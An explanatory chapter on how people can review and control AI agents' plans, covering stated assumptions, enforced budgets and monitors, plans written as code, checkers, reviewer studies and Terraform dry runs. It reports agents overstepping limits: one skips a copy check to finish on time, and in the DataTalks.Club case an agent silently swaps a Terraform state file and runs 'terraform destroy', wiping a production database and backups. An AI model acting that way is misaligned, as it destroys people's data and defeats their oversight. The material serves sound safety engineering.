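Suppose that at two o'clock every night, a report job reads the day's orders from the old server and emails the sales totals to managers. If this job were in the plan, it would have its own link from data-on-old, and the deletion would threaten that link. Postponing the deletion until after tonight's report would not help for long, because the job needs the data again tomorrow, so somebody has to point the job to the new server.

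However, a planner can detect threats only to the links it has, and nobody has told the agent about the report job. The plan only assumes, in step 5, that no other program reads the old server.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

Military planners face the same problem over much longer periods. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) presents a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army's long-range planning. Planners use it to identify the assumptions behind an existing plan. An important assumption is one that, if false, would require the organisation to change its plan significantly. In his later book of the same title, Dewar calls these assumptions load-bearing. Such an assumption is vulnerable if plausible events could make it false.

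Most assumptions are not worth a reviewer's time. Dewar mentions the assumption that the sun will rise tomorrow, which is load-bearing for almost any plan but hardly vulnerable. His main example is a first date on a restaurant patio. The other person may not be free, it may rain, and the planner may never have considered whether their date eats seafood.

For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, the method requires a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event that shows the assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. A shaping action, such as booking a table, makes the assumption more likely to hold. A hedging action prepares for the assumption's failure, as when someone with an unreliable car asks a neighbour beforehand about borrowing theirs.

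The assumption about the old server is load-bearing, because the company would not delete the data if it knew the report job needed it. The assumption is also vulnerable, because companies often have old scripts that few people remember. A connection to the old server from anything other than the application would be a signpost. Asking each department which programs it runs would be a shaping action, and keeping the old copy for a week would be a hedge.

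The reviewer can also test this assumption before the move by checking the old server's connection log, but she has to look back far enough. The last hour would show nothing suspicious, a full day would show the report job, and only a month would show a program that sends monthly invoices.

RAND's page introducing Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. Dewar advises writing the assumptions down and showing them to someone who did not make the plan. He suggests adding the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which invites the reader to supply what is missing. Nobody can list every assumption, but even a short list gives the reader something to object to. For example, a sales manager who has never seen the server might read the line in step 5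 and ask where her morning figures come from.

The evidence that this improves plans is mostly anecdotes from the people who developed the method. Dewar recalls pointing out to a manufacturer in late 2000 that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had fully considered the alternatives. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that the method works, and propose judging it by whether planners find it useful. That is a weak test, because a list of assumptions can reassure planners without improving their decisions.

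### Declared and enforced budgets

In the failed-disk example, PLANEX would start a second copy at minute 56, even though the copy had to start by minute 31. The triangle table does not include time, so preventing this requires a budget and a mechanism that acts on it.

A declared budget is only a figure in the plan, but it lets the reviewer see that the move stays within the limit unless the steps before writes resume together take over 50% longer than estimated. She can judge whether this margin is enough by comparing the estimates in the agent's earlier plans with the logs. The plan still fits if copies estimated at 40 minutes tend to take 52, but not if they tend to take 80. The minutes-off counter in the PDDL version is also a declared budget, because the validator adds up the durations in the domain file without measuring anything.

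To enforce a budget, a program outside the agent has to measure what the agent uses and stop it at the limit. An operating system can end a program after a set time. The software that sends requests to a language model can count tokens, the fragments of text by which providers usually charge, and stop sending requests when the budget runs out. Telling the agent to keep track of time doesn't enforce a time limit, because the agent may not do it.

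A badly placed limit can make things worse. If the monitor stops the agent at minute 90 and does nothing else, writes stay off and no program is left to turn them back on. The same can happen if the agent reaches a token limit halfway through the copy. The monitor therefore needs a fallback that turns writes back on at the old server, which an ordinary script can do without using tokens.

The latest start times also let the monitor act sooner. If the copy is still running at minute 71, the remaining 19 minutes are too short for the check and switch, so the monitor can turn writes back on at the old server immediately rather than keep customers waiting. This fallback is no longer safe after the switch, because the new server then has orders that the old one lacks.

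In the accident in the first section, the agent skipped the check to finish on time, so enforcing the time limit alone would not have prevented the accident and might have made it more likely. The monitor must also block the switch until copy-checked is true, and it should get that fact from the program that compares the records, not from the agent.

### Whether stated assumptions help people find errors

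A program can reliably act on annotations, but a person must first notice and understand them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) investigates this in three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research interface for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and inspect a record of its actions afterwards. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

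In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed. These assumptions determined the answer but were hard to spot among long descriptions of clicks and searches.

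The researchers then tried three shorter formats. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation format explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions. Participants saw finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct.

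| Format | Correct judgements on wrong answers | Correct judgements overall | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took longest, and participants went back to the full record more often when using it. The comparison is rough because each format had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from easier questions, and the gap between 39% and 65% amounts to six judgements. The participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process. This is a concern for anyone who approves plans, because a plan also outlines a process, and all five steps of the database move look reasonable.

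For the third study, the researchers built an interface that combined the specification with the full record. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half the answers were wrong.

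Participants found errors faster with the new interface. When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the standard interface. The effect in Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, is −0.65. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by a pooled standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives −0.67, and a correction for small samples reduces this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

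Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% to 77%, or from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37 (g = 0.18). The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When participants missed an error, their confidence was higher with the new interface, rising from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85).

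These figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence runs from about zero to 1.88, and the one for the time saved includes zero. Both calculations also treat several judgements by one person as if they came from different people. Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have reduced the differences between conditions. The study gives little reason to expect much from lists of assumptions, but it is too small to show that they are useless.

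The ticks may be part of the problem, because the researchers prepared the lists by hand from the agent's own account. A requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Participants tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. For the database plan, showing the connection log next to the assumption would probably be better than showing a tick. Even that might not be enough, since some participants in the second study accepted wrong answers because they came with supporting evidence.

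Participants in the second and third studies judged finished runs. A reviewer reading a plan has no result to compare with her expectations, but she can still change an assumption before it causes damage. Several participants in the third study wanted to edit the lists and have the agent act on the changes, and three disagreed with assumptions it had made.

But some assumptions do not exist yet when she approves the plan. The aquarium agent had no reason to estimate the youth price until after it had failed to find that price. An agent would have to add such assumptions to the list as it works and decide which ones justify interrupting her. Participants in the first study liked being asked clarifying questions, and two wanted to get all the questions at once.

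## Plans written as programs

With an annotated plan, the agent still has to turn each line into commands, and it may omit a check when it does. An agent can avoid this step by writing the plan as a program. The reviewer then reads the text the computer will execute, including any conditions and time limits.

### Robot plans in Python

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had a language model write short Python programs that served as a robot's plans. The model receives a list of available functions and several examples, each with an instruction in English and the code that carries it out. Some functions report what the robot's cameras detect, and others move its arm. A new instruction comes last, as a comment, and the model continues with code. A result might look like this:

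```
# shift the cup right in 5 cm steps until it is past the plate
while get_pos('cup')[0] < get_pos('plate')[0]:
    target = get_pos('cup') + [0.05, 0]
    put_first_on_second('cup', target)
```

The function get_pos returns an object's position on the table, and [0] selects the left-to-right coordinate. The robot moves the cup 5 centimetres at a time, locating both objects before each move, and stops when the cup is no longer to the left of the plate. The system checks each program before running it and rejects any that contain import statements, names that begin with two underscores, or calls to exec or eval, two Python functions that run text as code.

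Earlier systems often planned in English, using a fixed set of robot skills. If asked to move a Coke can a bit to the right, they might produce the step "move a bit right", which works only if the robot already has such a skill. The program by Liang and colleagues adds 0.1 to one of the gripper's coordinates, so a reader can see how far "a bit" is. In simulated multi-step tasks where both the instructions and the objects were new, programs also succeeded more often, 80% of the time compared with 64% for a language model that planned in English.

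The first program may be only part of the plan. If it calls a function that doesn't exist, the system has the language model write that function, and then any missing functions that the new one calls. A reviewer needs to see all of these functions as well as the first program.

A program can also test its own assumptions. In *ProgPrompt*, Singh, Blukis and colleagues (2022) had language models write household plans with assertions, which are conditions that the system tests at a given point. In a plan for putting salmon in a microwave, one assertion requires the robot to be close to the salmon before grabbing it. If the robot is too far away, it goes to find the salmon first. Assertions are like preconditions in PDDL, except that each one also includes an action to take if the condition fails.

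In a simulated home, GPT-3's plans completed 34% of tasks with assertions and 28% without. When Singh and colleagues left out the explanatory comments, the plans completed 30% with assertions and 18% without. They ran only ten tasks, five times each, so the difference between 34% and 28% could be due to chance. A language model judged whether each assertion held, and it could be wrong. The study's real robot arm ran without assertions.

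Robots still use this approach. *RLE-Bench* (2026) describes writing controller code as a predominant use of coding agents in robotics, and *CaP-X* (2026) reports an agent with near human-level reliability on several manipulation tasks. Such agents are more robust when they repeatedly run code, examine the result and write more code. This also makes review harder, because the later code does not exist when the reviewer approves the first program.

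Even a complete program describes physical work only roughly. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) points out that code is discrete and symbolic, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random. The loop above, for example, never ends if the cup keeps slipping out of the gripper.

### Scripts written by software agents

Software agents have usually called their tools one at a time. The model writes a message in JSON, a text format for structured data, naming a tool and its inputs. It chooses its next call after seeing the result, so the full sequence exists only afterwards, in the log. Newer agents can instead write a script containing many calls, which someone could review before any of them runs.

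*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with JSON calls in 14 models on 309 tasks. Scripts did at least as well in 11 of the models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 72.2% with JSON calls and 82.8% with scripts, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both. Three older OpenAI models scored between 20 and 27 points lower with scripts because they wrote line breaks in a form that Python rejects. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded their inputs, so the test measured whether a model could write the right calls, not whether its script could handle a real service's replies.

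Scripts also save money. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared them with ordinary calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Scripts reduced token use by 70% to 90% in three models. Success rose by 13.4 points for Qwen and 19.3 for Nemotron, but the 2.5-point gain for Gemma could have been due to chance.

Claude Code can write a JavaScript program, called a dynamic workflow, that runs other agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* says a workflow can run tens to hundreds of agents in one session. According to Anthropic's documentation, "A workflow moves the plan into code." The script determines when agents start and what happens to their results, but each agent chooses its own steps. Scripts cannot read the clock or generate random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to agents.

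### The database move in ten lines

As a Python script, the database move could look like this:

```
 1  old, new = "db-old", "db-new"
 2  stop_writes(old)
 3  copied = False
 4  while not copied and minutes_off() <= 31:
 5      copied = copy_database(old, new)
 6  if copied and records_match(old, new):
 7      switch_application(new)
 8      delete_database(old)
 9  else:
10      resume_writes(old)
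```

Lines 4 and 5 repeat the copy if it crashes, provided a new attempt can start by minute 31. If the copy succeeds and the records match, the script switches the application to the new server, where writes resume, and deletes the old copy. Otherwise it turns writes back on at the old server.

The original English plan did not cover a failed check. From the program, a reader can work out that line 10 would run, customers could save changes again, and the old data would remain. She can also see which server each command affects, and she can find a fault in the time limit. Line 4 tests the limit only when a copy starts, so a copy that takes two hours would keep writes disabled for more than two hours.

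However, much of the behaviour is inside functions that the script only names. For instance, records_match might compare every record or just count them. If copy_database fails, it might return False, as line 5 assumes, or raise an error, which would stop the script at line 5 and leave writes off until somebody noticed.

The script's behaviour can also depend on data it reads while running. If line 1 took the server names from a settings file, the reviewer could not tell which database line 8 deletes without knowing what the file will contain tonight. This is especially dangerous when a script assembles a command from pieces of text:

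```
run("rm -r /backups/" + name)
```

On most servers, `rm -r` deletes a folder and everything in it. This line deletes one set of backups if `name` is "customers", but all of them if `name` is empty.

Some functions call another language model. In *Code as Policies*, parse_obj uses one to work out which object a phrase such as "the left most block" refers to. An agent could replace records_match with a function that uses a model to check whether the copy looks complete. Line 6 would look almost the same, but a reader could not predict the result from the script.

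### What a checking program can decide

No tool can tell a reviewer, correctly and for every script, whether the script will ever delete the old database. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

No tool can always predict what a script will do, because a script's behaviour can depend on whether a calculation ever finishes. For any calculation that does not touch the database, someone could write a script that runs it and then deletes the old copy. The deletion happens only if the calculation finishes, so a tool that could always predict the deletion could also predict whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation. If one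 could, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping otherwise.

Strictly speaking, the theorem is about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many for a tool to check them all.

Tools can still analyse particular programs despite Rice's theorem, and the ten-line script is easy to analyse. A tool can also be conservative, approving only scripts it can prove safe and rejecting the rest, including some harmless ones. For example, it could reject any script in which delete_database appears outside an "if" that tests records_match. The check in *Code as Policies* also examines only a program's text. It blocks some dangerous Python features but cannot determine whether an allowed movement will knock over a glass.

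A company can go further and restrict the language in which agents write plans. Suppose a plan may not contain loops or define functions. It may only make calls from a fixed list, all of which always finish, and use "if" statements that test yes-or-no answers from those calls. A checker can then decide whether a plan could ever delete the old database without first getting a yes from records_match. There are finitely many routes through the plan, and the checker can follow each one. With a single attempt at the copy, and without the time test, the database script has three:

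| Copy finishes? | Records match? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not tested | Resume writes |
| Yes | No | Resume writes |
| Yes | Yes | Switch, then delete |

The only route that includes a deletion has a successful comparison before the deletion, so the plan passes. Twenty `if` statements in a row would give about a million routes, which a computer can still check. The language could also allow retries, because a loop with a fixed maximum number of repeats is a shorter way of writing the same lines several times. But the result holds only if `records_match` really compares the records, much as a PDDL validator's result holds only if its domain file is correct.

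Restricting the language used to write plans can make agents less capable. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes a system that writes a complete plan for a web task before carrying it out. The system first wrote its plans as JSON documents, with a limited set of operations for filtering, repetition and conditions, and a later version wrote them as ordinary code. After the change, average success across four websites with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 66.9% to 82.4%. The gains were larger on shopping sites, where an agent may have to rank results from several pages.

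Losing 15 points is a lot when an agent is only looking for a product, but a company might accept that loss when a plan could delete its customer data. The company could also let agents write ordinary code to read and compare data, and require the restricted language only for commands that change something.

### How well people find mistakes in code

People still have to judge what a checker can't, and they miss many errors even in short pieces of code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with an assertion about its result written by a language model, and judged whether the assertion was correct. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the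 incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and there was no sign that experience helped.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, listing each item once. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would have rejected some correct results. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake.

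Explanations in English did not make programmers more accurate. Programmers did worse with comments that left out part of the assertion than with complete ones, and the incomplete comments made them more confident than no comment did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the assertions. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones might be just as hard to spot.

Missing checks seem particularly easy to overlook. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java that the researchers had written. In the version given to 80 of them, the code assembled a database command from strings, which can let an attacker insert commands, and 52 found the problem. In the version given to the other 66, the code accepted a number without checking that it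 was in a sensible range, and only 14 noticed. Braz and colleagues then warned the 52 people who had missed the unchecked number that the code contained a vulnerability, and 7 of them found it.

The database script has a missing check too. Line 8 deletes the old copy without testing whether the switch in line 7 worked. If switch_application returns False when it fails, the script carries on, and the application is left pointing to a server with no data. The checker for the restricted language would approve this plan, because its rule covers only the comparison of records. In the PDDL version, the precondition app-on-new prevents the mistake. The script needs the same condition:

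```
if switch_application(new):
    delete_database(old)
```

Telling reviewers what to look for can help. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 150 participants in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the code. For the database script, asking reviewers to look for anything that could destroy data might therefore be more useful than giving them a long form.

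Simply labelling code as machine-written may achieve less. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners and found that they looked at code with this label for up to 60% longer, but no more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure whether the extra time helped the practitioners find defects.

Often no person comments on an agent's code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared code base. Among the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% had comments only from AI reviewers, 8.08% only from people, and the rest from both. People may have read some of the others without commenting. AI reviews don't necessarily make human reviewers better at finding serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*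 (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious ones they found.

### Who should approve a script

When a plan is written as a program, the system can run exactly what the reviewer approved, which is a major advantage over a plan in English. In the accident in the first section, the agent skipped the check because the copy was slow. It could not have done this if a separate program had run the approved script and the agent had no other access to the servers. That program would also have to confirm that neither the script nor the functions it calls had changed since the approval. If the script starts other agents, the guarantee does not cover the steps they choose.

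The disadvantage is that fewer people can read a program. The sales manager probably can't tell what line 4 does. She could read an English summary, or pseudo-code, which keeps a program's structure without its exact syntax. But then she would be approving the summary, and somebody else would have to check that it matches the script. The results on incomplete comments suggest that an incomplete summary could make her more confident in a plan she has misunderstood.

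For the database move, the script is worth the trouble because a mistake could destroy customer data and the company presumably has a programmer who can read ten lines. The sales manager should approve the date and length of the interruption in English, while the programmer approves the script and a checker tests the rule about deletion. These steps would not show how many records line 8 will delete tonight. That requires a preview based on the current state of the servers.

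## Previewing changes before they are made: Terraform and other dry runs

A dry run reports what a command would change without making the changes. The best-known example for servers and networks is the preview in HashiCorp's Terraform. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) puts Terraform's market share at 62%.

Terraform's users write a configuration, a set of text files describing the servers, networks and other resources they want, and Terraform works out the steps needed to reach that state. The configuration is like the goal in a PDDL problem file, but Terraform gets the initial state from the cloud provider instead of relying on someone to enter it correctly.

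### From configuration to diff

Terraform also keeps a state file, its own record of the resources it manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a preview starts from this record and checks it against the real resources. The full cycle is as follows:

1. Terraform looks up each resource in the state file and reads its current settings from the cloud provider.
2. It compares these settings with the configuration.
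3. It prints a diff of what it would create, change, replace or destroy.
4. It asks for approval.
5. It makes the changes and updates the state file.

The accuracy of a Terraform plan depends on the state file. If a server is missing from that file, Terraform doesn't look for it and will propose to create it, even if the server has been running for years.

### The database move as a diff

Suppose the company's database server is in a data centre called zone-a, and the new one should be in zone-b. The agent takes a shortcut and changes the zone in the existing server's entry. With simplified resource names, the preview might look like this:

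```
  # database_server.customers must be replaced
-/+ resource "database_server" "customers" {
      ~ address = "db-old.internal" -> (known after apply)
      ~ zone    = "zone-a" -> "zone-b"  # forces replacement
        # (12 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

  # dns_record.customers will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "dns_record" "customers" {
      ~ target = "db-old.internal" -> (known after apply)
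    }

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means Terraform will destroy the old server and then create a new one. The next line gives the old server's address and shows "known after apply" for the new one, because the provider assigns the new address only when it creates the server. The agent edited only the zone setting, and the comment beside it gives the reason for the replacement, which is that Terraform cannot move an existing server between zones.

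The second block describes the name the application uses to find its database. The symbol `~` means that Terraform will change this entry without replacing it. The entry's new value is also unknown, because it depends on the new server's address.

This plan would destroy the customer data. The new server starts empty, and nothing in the plan copies the records to it. The records don't appear in the preview because Terraform manages the server, not its contents. A reviewer has to know that destroying a database server usually destroys the data on it. The last line of the preview, with one server added and one destroyed, makes the change look like a safe move.

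A small edit can force Terraform to replace a resource, as changing one secret value does in HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*. The preview hides the secret's value, so a reviewer can see that it will change but not whether the new value is right.

A better plan would add the new server as a separate resource and leave the old one unchanged, and its last line would be "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". The agent would then use other tools to stop writes, copy the data and check the copy, so those three of the original five steps would not appear in any Terraform preview. A second preview would cover the switch to the new server, and a third would cover deleting the old one.

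Terraform can also print the plan as structured data, listing the actions for each resource. For the shortcut, the entry for the database server would contain "delete" and "create". A short program could reject every plan that deletes this server unless someone has authorised the deletion separately, which would catch deletions that a tired reviewer might miss.

### Speculative and saved plans

Terraform calls a preview made only for reading a speculative plan. If a reviewer approves this plan and the agent later runs `terraform apply`, Terraform makes a new plan, which may differ from the one she read. In interactive use, Terraform shows the new plan and asks for approval again. With the `-auto-approve` option, it applies the new plan without asking, even though she approved only the earlier one.

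Terraform saves the plan to a file when run with the `-out` option. When someone passes this file to `terraform apply`, Terraform makes only the changes in it. A company that wants its agents to follow approved plans should therefore use saved plans.

However, Terraform does not ask for confirmation before applying a saved plan. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that Terraform treats passing the file as approval. An agent that can both save and apply a plan can therefore approve its own work, so, as with the Python script, a separate program should apply the file. The reviewer can read the saved plan with `terraform show`, which prints it in the same form as an ordinary preview.

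Even a saved plan may be only partly carried out. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, point out that Terraform has no built-in way to undo a failed deployment. If the third of five changes fails, the first two stay in place, leaving the company with a mix of old and new infrastructure that nobody reviewed.

### When the world changes after the preview

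Suppose the reviewer approves the deletion of the old server on Friday and the agent applies the saved plan on Monday. Terraform checks for stale plans, but the check catches only some of the changes that could have happened over the weekend.

A contributor explains the check in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread that a user called kansberry started on HashiCorp's forum. Each version of the state file has a serial number, which increases when Terraform saves a new version, and a lineage, an identifier shared by all versions of the same file. A saved plan contains both values, and Terraform refuses to apply it unless both match the latest state file. The consequences for the database are as follows:

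| Event over the weekend | Does the check stop the plan? |
|---|---|
| Another Terraform run adds a web server | Yes, the serial number is higher |
| Somebody swaps in a state file from another project | Yes, the lineage is different |
| An engineer enlarges the old server through the provider's website | No |
| A colleague sets up a new report that reads the old server | No |

The check can therefore reject a plan because of an irrelevant web server and accept one that would break a colleague's report. When it rejects a plan, the reviewer has to read a new one, and Terraform has no command for comparing the two. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another thread on the forum, suggests printing both plans as text and comparing them.

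Making a new plan just before applying it reduces the problem but does not remove it. Yang and colleagues describe how engineers often bypass Terraform, for instance to fix an urgent fault through the provider's website. The next preview will usually show Terraform reversing the fix, because the fix is not in the configuration. If the engineer created something new, such as a second backup server, the preview will not show it. Reviewers should also ask which options the agent used, because with `-refresh=false` Terraform skips the lookup in step 1 and relies on its old records.

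When several agents work at once, their previews can become wrong within seconds. *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent is trying to delete a virtual machine permanently while another is trying to delete and recreate it. If the second agent deletes the machine first, the first agent gets an error, keeps retrying, and eventually deletes the replacement. Both plans were sensible when the agents made them. Li and colleagues are building a layer between agents and cloud providers that would detect such conflicts and tell each agent the other's goal, which an ordinary error message does not include.

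### Kubernetes and CloudFormation

Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, offers a server-side dry run. The user sends the real request, marked as a dry run, and the server checks permissions, fills in default values and applies the company's rules, but does not store the result. This catches errors that a check on the user's laptop would miss. Some values, such as generated names, may differ in the real run. Because Kubernetes starts applications only after it has stored a request, the dry run cannot show whether the application would start or whether any machine has room for it.

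CloudFormation is Amazon's tool for describing resources on its cloud platform, AWS. Its previews, called change sets, list the resources that an update would add, modify or remove, and show whether a modification requires a replacement. Sometimes this is marked "conditional" because it depends on a value that is not yet available. The user then executes that same change set, much like a saved Terraform plan. The update can still fail, for example because the account has reached its limit on the number of servers. If it fails, CloudFormation normally returns the resources to their previous state, which Terraform does not do.

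### What a diff leaves out

A diff lists the differences between two states but leaves out much of what a reviewer cares about, including the reasons for a change. The preview above shows that the replacement is due to the change of zone, but not why the company wants its database in zone-b or whether anybody asked for that.

The application will have no database from the moment Terraform destroys the old server until the new one is ready and the name points to it. The preview doesn't show how long that will take either, so a reviewer can't use it to check the downtime against the 90-minute limit. The ordinary preview also doesn't include a price, although HashiCorp's commercial service can estimate costs from the plan.

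The diff omits effects on systems that Terraform doesn't manage. It would not show how a change affects the nightly backup program or the report job, because neither is in the configuration. A configuration can also tell Terraform to run a script when it creates a server, but Terraform does not work out in advance what the script will do. If the script deletes old backups, the count in the last line will not include those deletions.

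For the database, the agent's annotated plan and the diff work best together. The annotated plan gives the purpose, the timing and the assumptions. The diff is better evidence of which resources will change, because Terraform, not the agent, calculates it from the configuration.

### Valid configurations that fail or do harm

Zhang and colleagues had six language models write CloudFormation files for 153 tasks and deployed the files in a test account. Of the files that passed the syntax checks, 42.7% failed on deployment. The most common error was a required value that the model had left blank, often because it had written the file as if a network or key already existed. Files can also refer to a machine image that the provider has withdrawn, which checking the text alone would not reveal.

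The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Even the older models' average success rate rose from 24.6% on the first attempt to 74.8% within fifteen when they received error messages and could try again. In *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) also found that their system did better with feedback from deployment, scoring 74.02 on a benchmark of Terraform tasks with it and 56.93 without it.

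These failures got past static checks, which are weaker than a Terraform preview because they do not query the cloud provider. A preview would catch some of these failures, but it does not attempt the changes, so it can miss a quota or permission problem that appears only when the provider tries to create something.

A plan can also be valid and still fail to do what its author wanted. In *TerraProbe* (2026), Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas asked language models to repair security weaknesses that a scanner had flagged in Terraform files. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83.3% of 96 repairs removed the scanner's warning, but only 39.6% led to a valid plan, partly because the test environment could not load some of the files' dependencies. More worrying were 14 repairs of real projects for which the researchers could compare the plans before and after. Reviewers judged that 10 of these had removed the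 warning but left the weakness in place. In one type of case, the model rearranged a rule that granted access to every resource, so the scanner no longer recognised it. The plan was still valid because Terraform allows rules that grant access to everything.

A successful run also doesn't prove that the result matches the preview. *RIVA* (2026) describes how a silent error at the cloud provider could leave a web server without its intended security group, the rules that control who can connect to it, while Terraform reports success. The test order in the annotated plan is therefore still worth placing after the switch in the database move.

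### The DataTalks.Club database

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent destroyed the servers and database behind DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata, and Fortune (2026) also reported it. Grigorev covers Terraform in his own courses, according to Rootly's interview with him, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

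Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a small website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he added it to the platform's existing Terraform configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one.

Claude ran `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. Without the state file, Terraform treated the whole platform as missing and began creating it again. Grigorev had not reviewed the plan himself. He noticed the long list of new resources only after the apply had started, asked Claude about it and stopped the run, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

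Grigorev told Claude to use Amazon's command-line tool to find the duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer for Claude to use for comparison. Claude unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Claude then said it would use `terraform destroy`, because Terraform had created the resources and removing them that way would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

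The command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file. It removed the database, the network and the load balancers, along with the automatic backups.

Terraform also produces a preview for this command, which should have listed the production database among the resources to destroy. Normally it then warns that there is no undo and waits for someone to type "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the loss to an auto-approve command, which would have skipped that confirmation. He does not say what the preview contained or whether anyone read it. He had Claude's explanation in English, which was reasonable for the duplicates, but the scope of the command depended on a file that had changed without his knowledge.

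If Claude had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before it replaced the state file, the loss might have been prevented. Terraform would probably have refused to apply that plan after the replacement, because the two state files had separate histories. A plan saved after the replacement would have passed the check and destroyed the platform, unless somebody had read the list of changes and stopped it.

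AWS found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, about 24 hours after the deletion. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reads every plan and runs it himself. He also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform does not manage. Reading every plan works only while he pays attention, which is hard to keep up when nearly all plans are harmless, but deletion protection and separate backups still work when his attention lapses.

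Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, mention a similar accident at PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted the production database and its backups. They gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task in sealed test environments, with instructions that ranged from exact to vague, and let them act without asking for confirmation. In the runs where an agent acted, it affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Vague references such as "the old one" were the main cause of actions on the wrong target. A diff helps because it has to name the resource that the agent took "the old one" to mean.

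### Which actions an agent can preview

A program can preview an action if it can read the current state, calculate how the action would change it, and stop before making the change. File edits meet these conditions, which is why programmers routinely review them as diffs. Many database commands meet them too. The agent can count the records that line 8 of the Python script would delete tonight. It can often preview a more complicated command by running it inside a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still cancel. It then reports the number of affected records and cancels the transaction.

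Being able to preview an action doesn't mean being able to undo it. Terraform can precisely preview the deletion of a server, but deleting the server still destroys its data.

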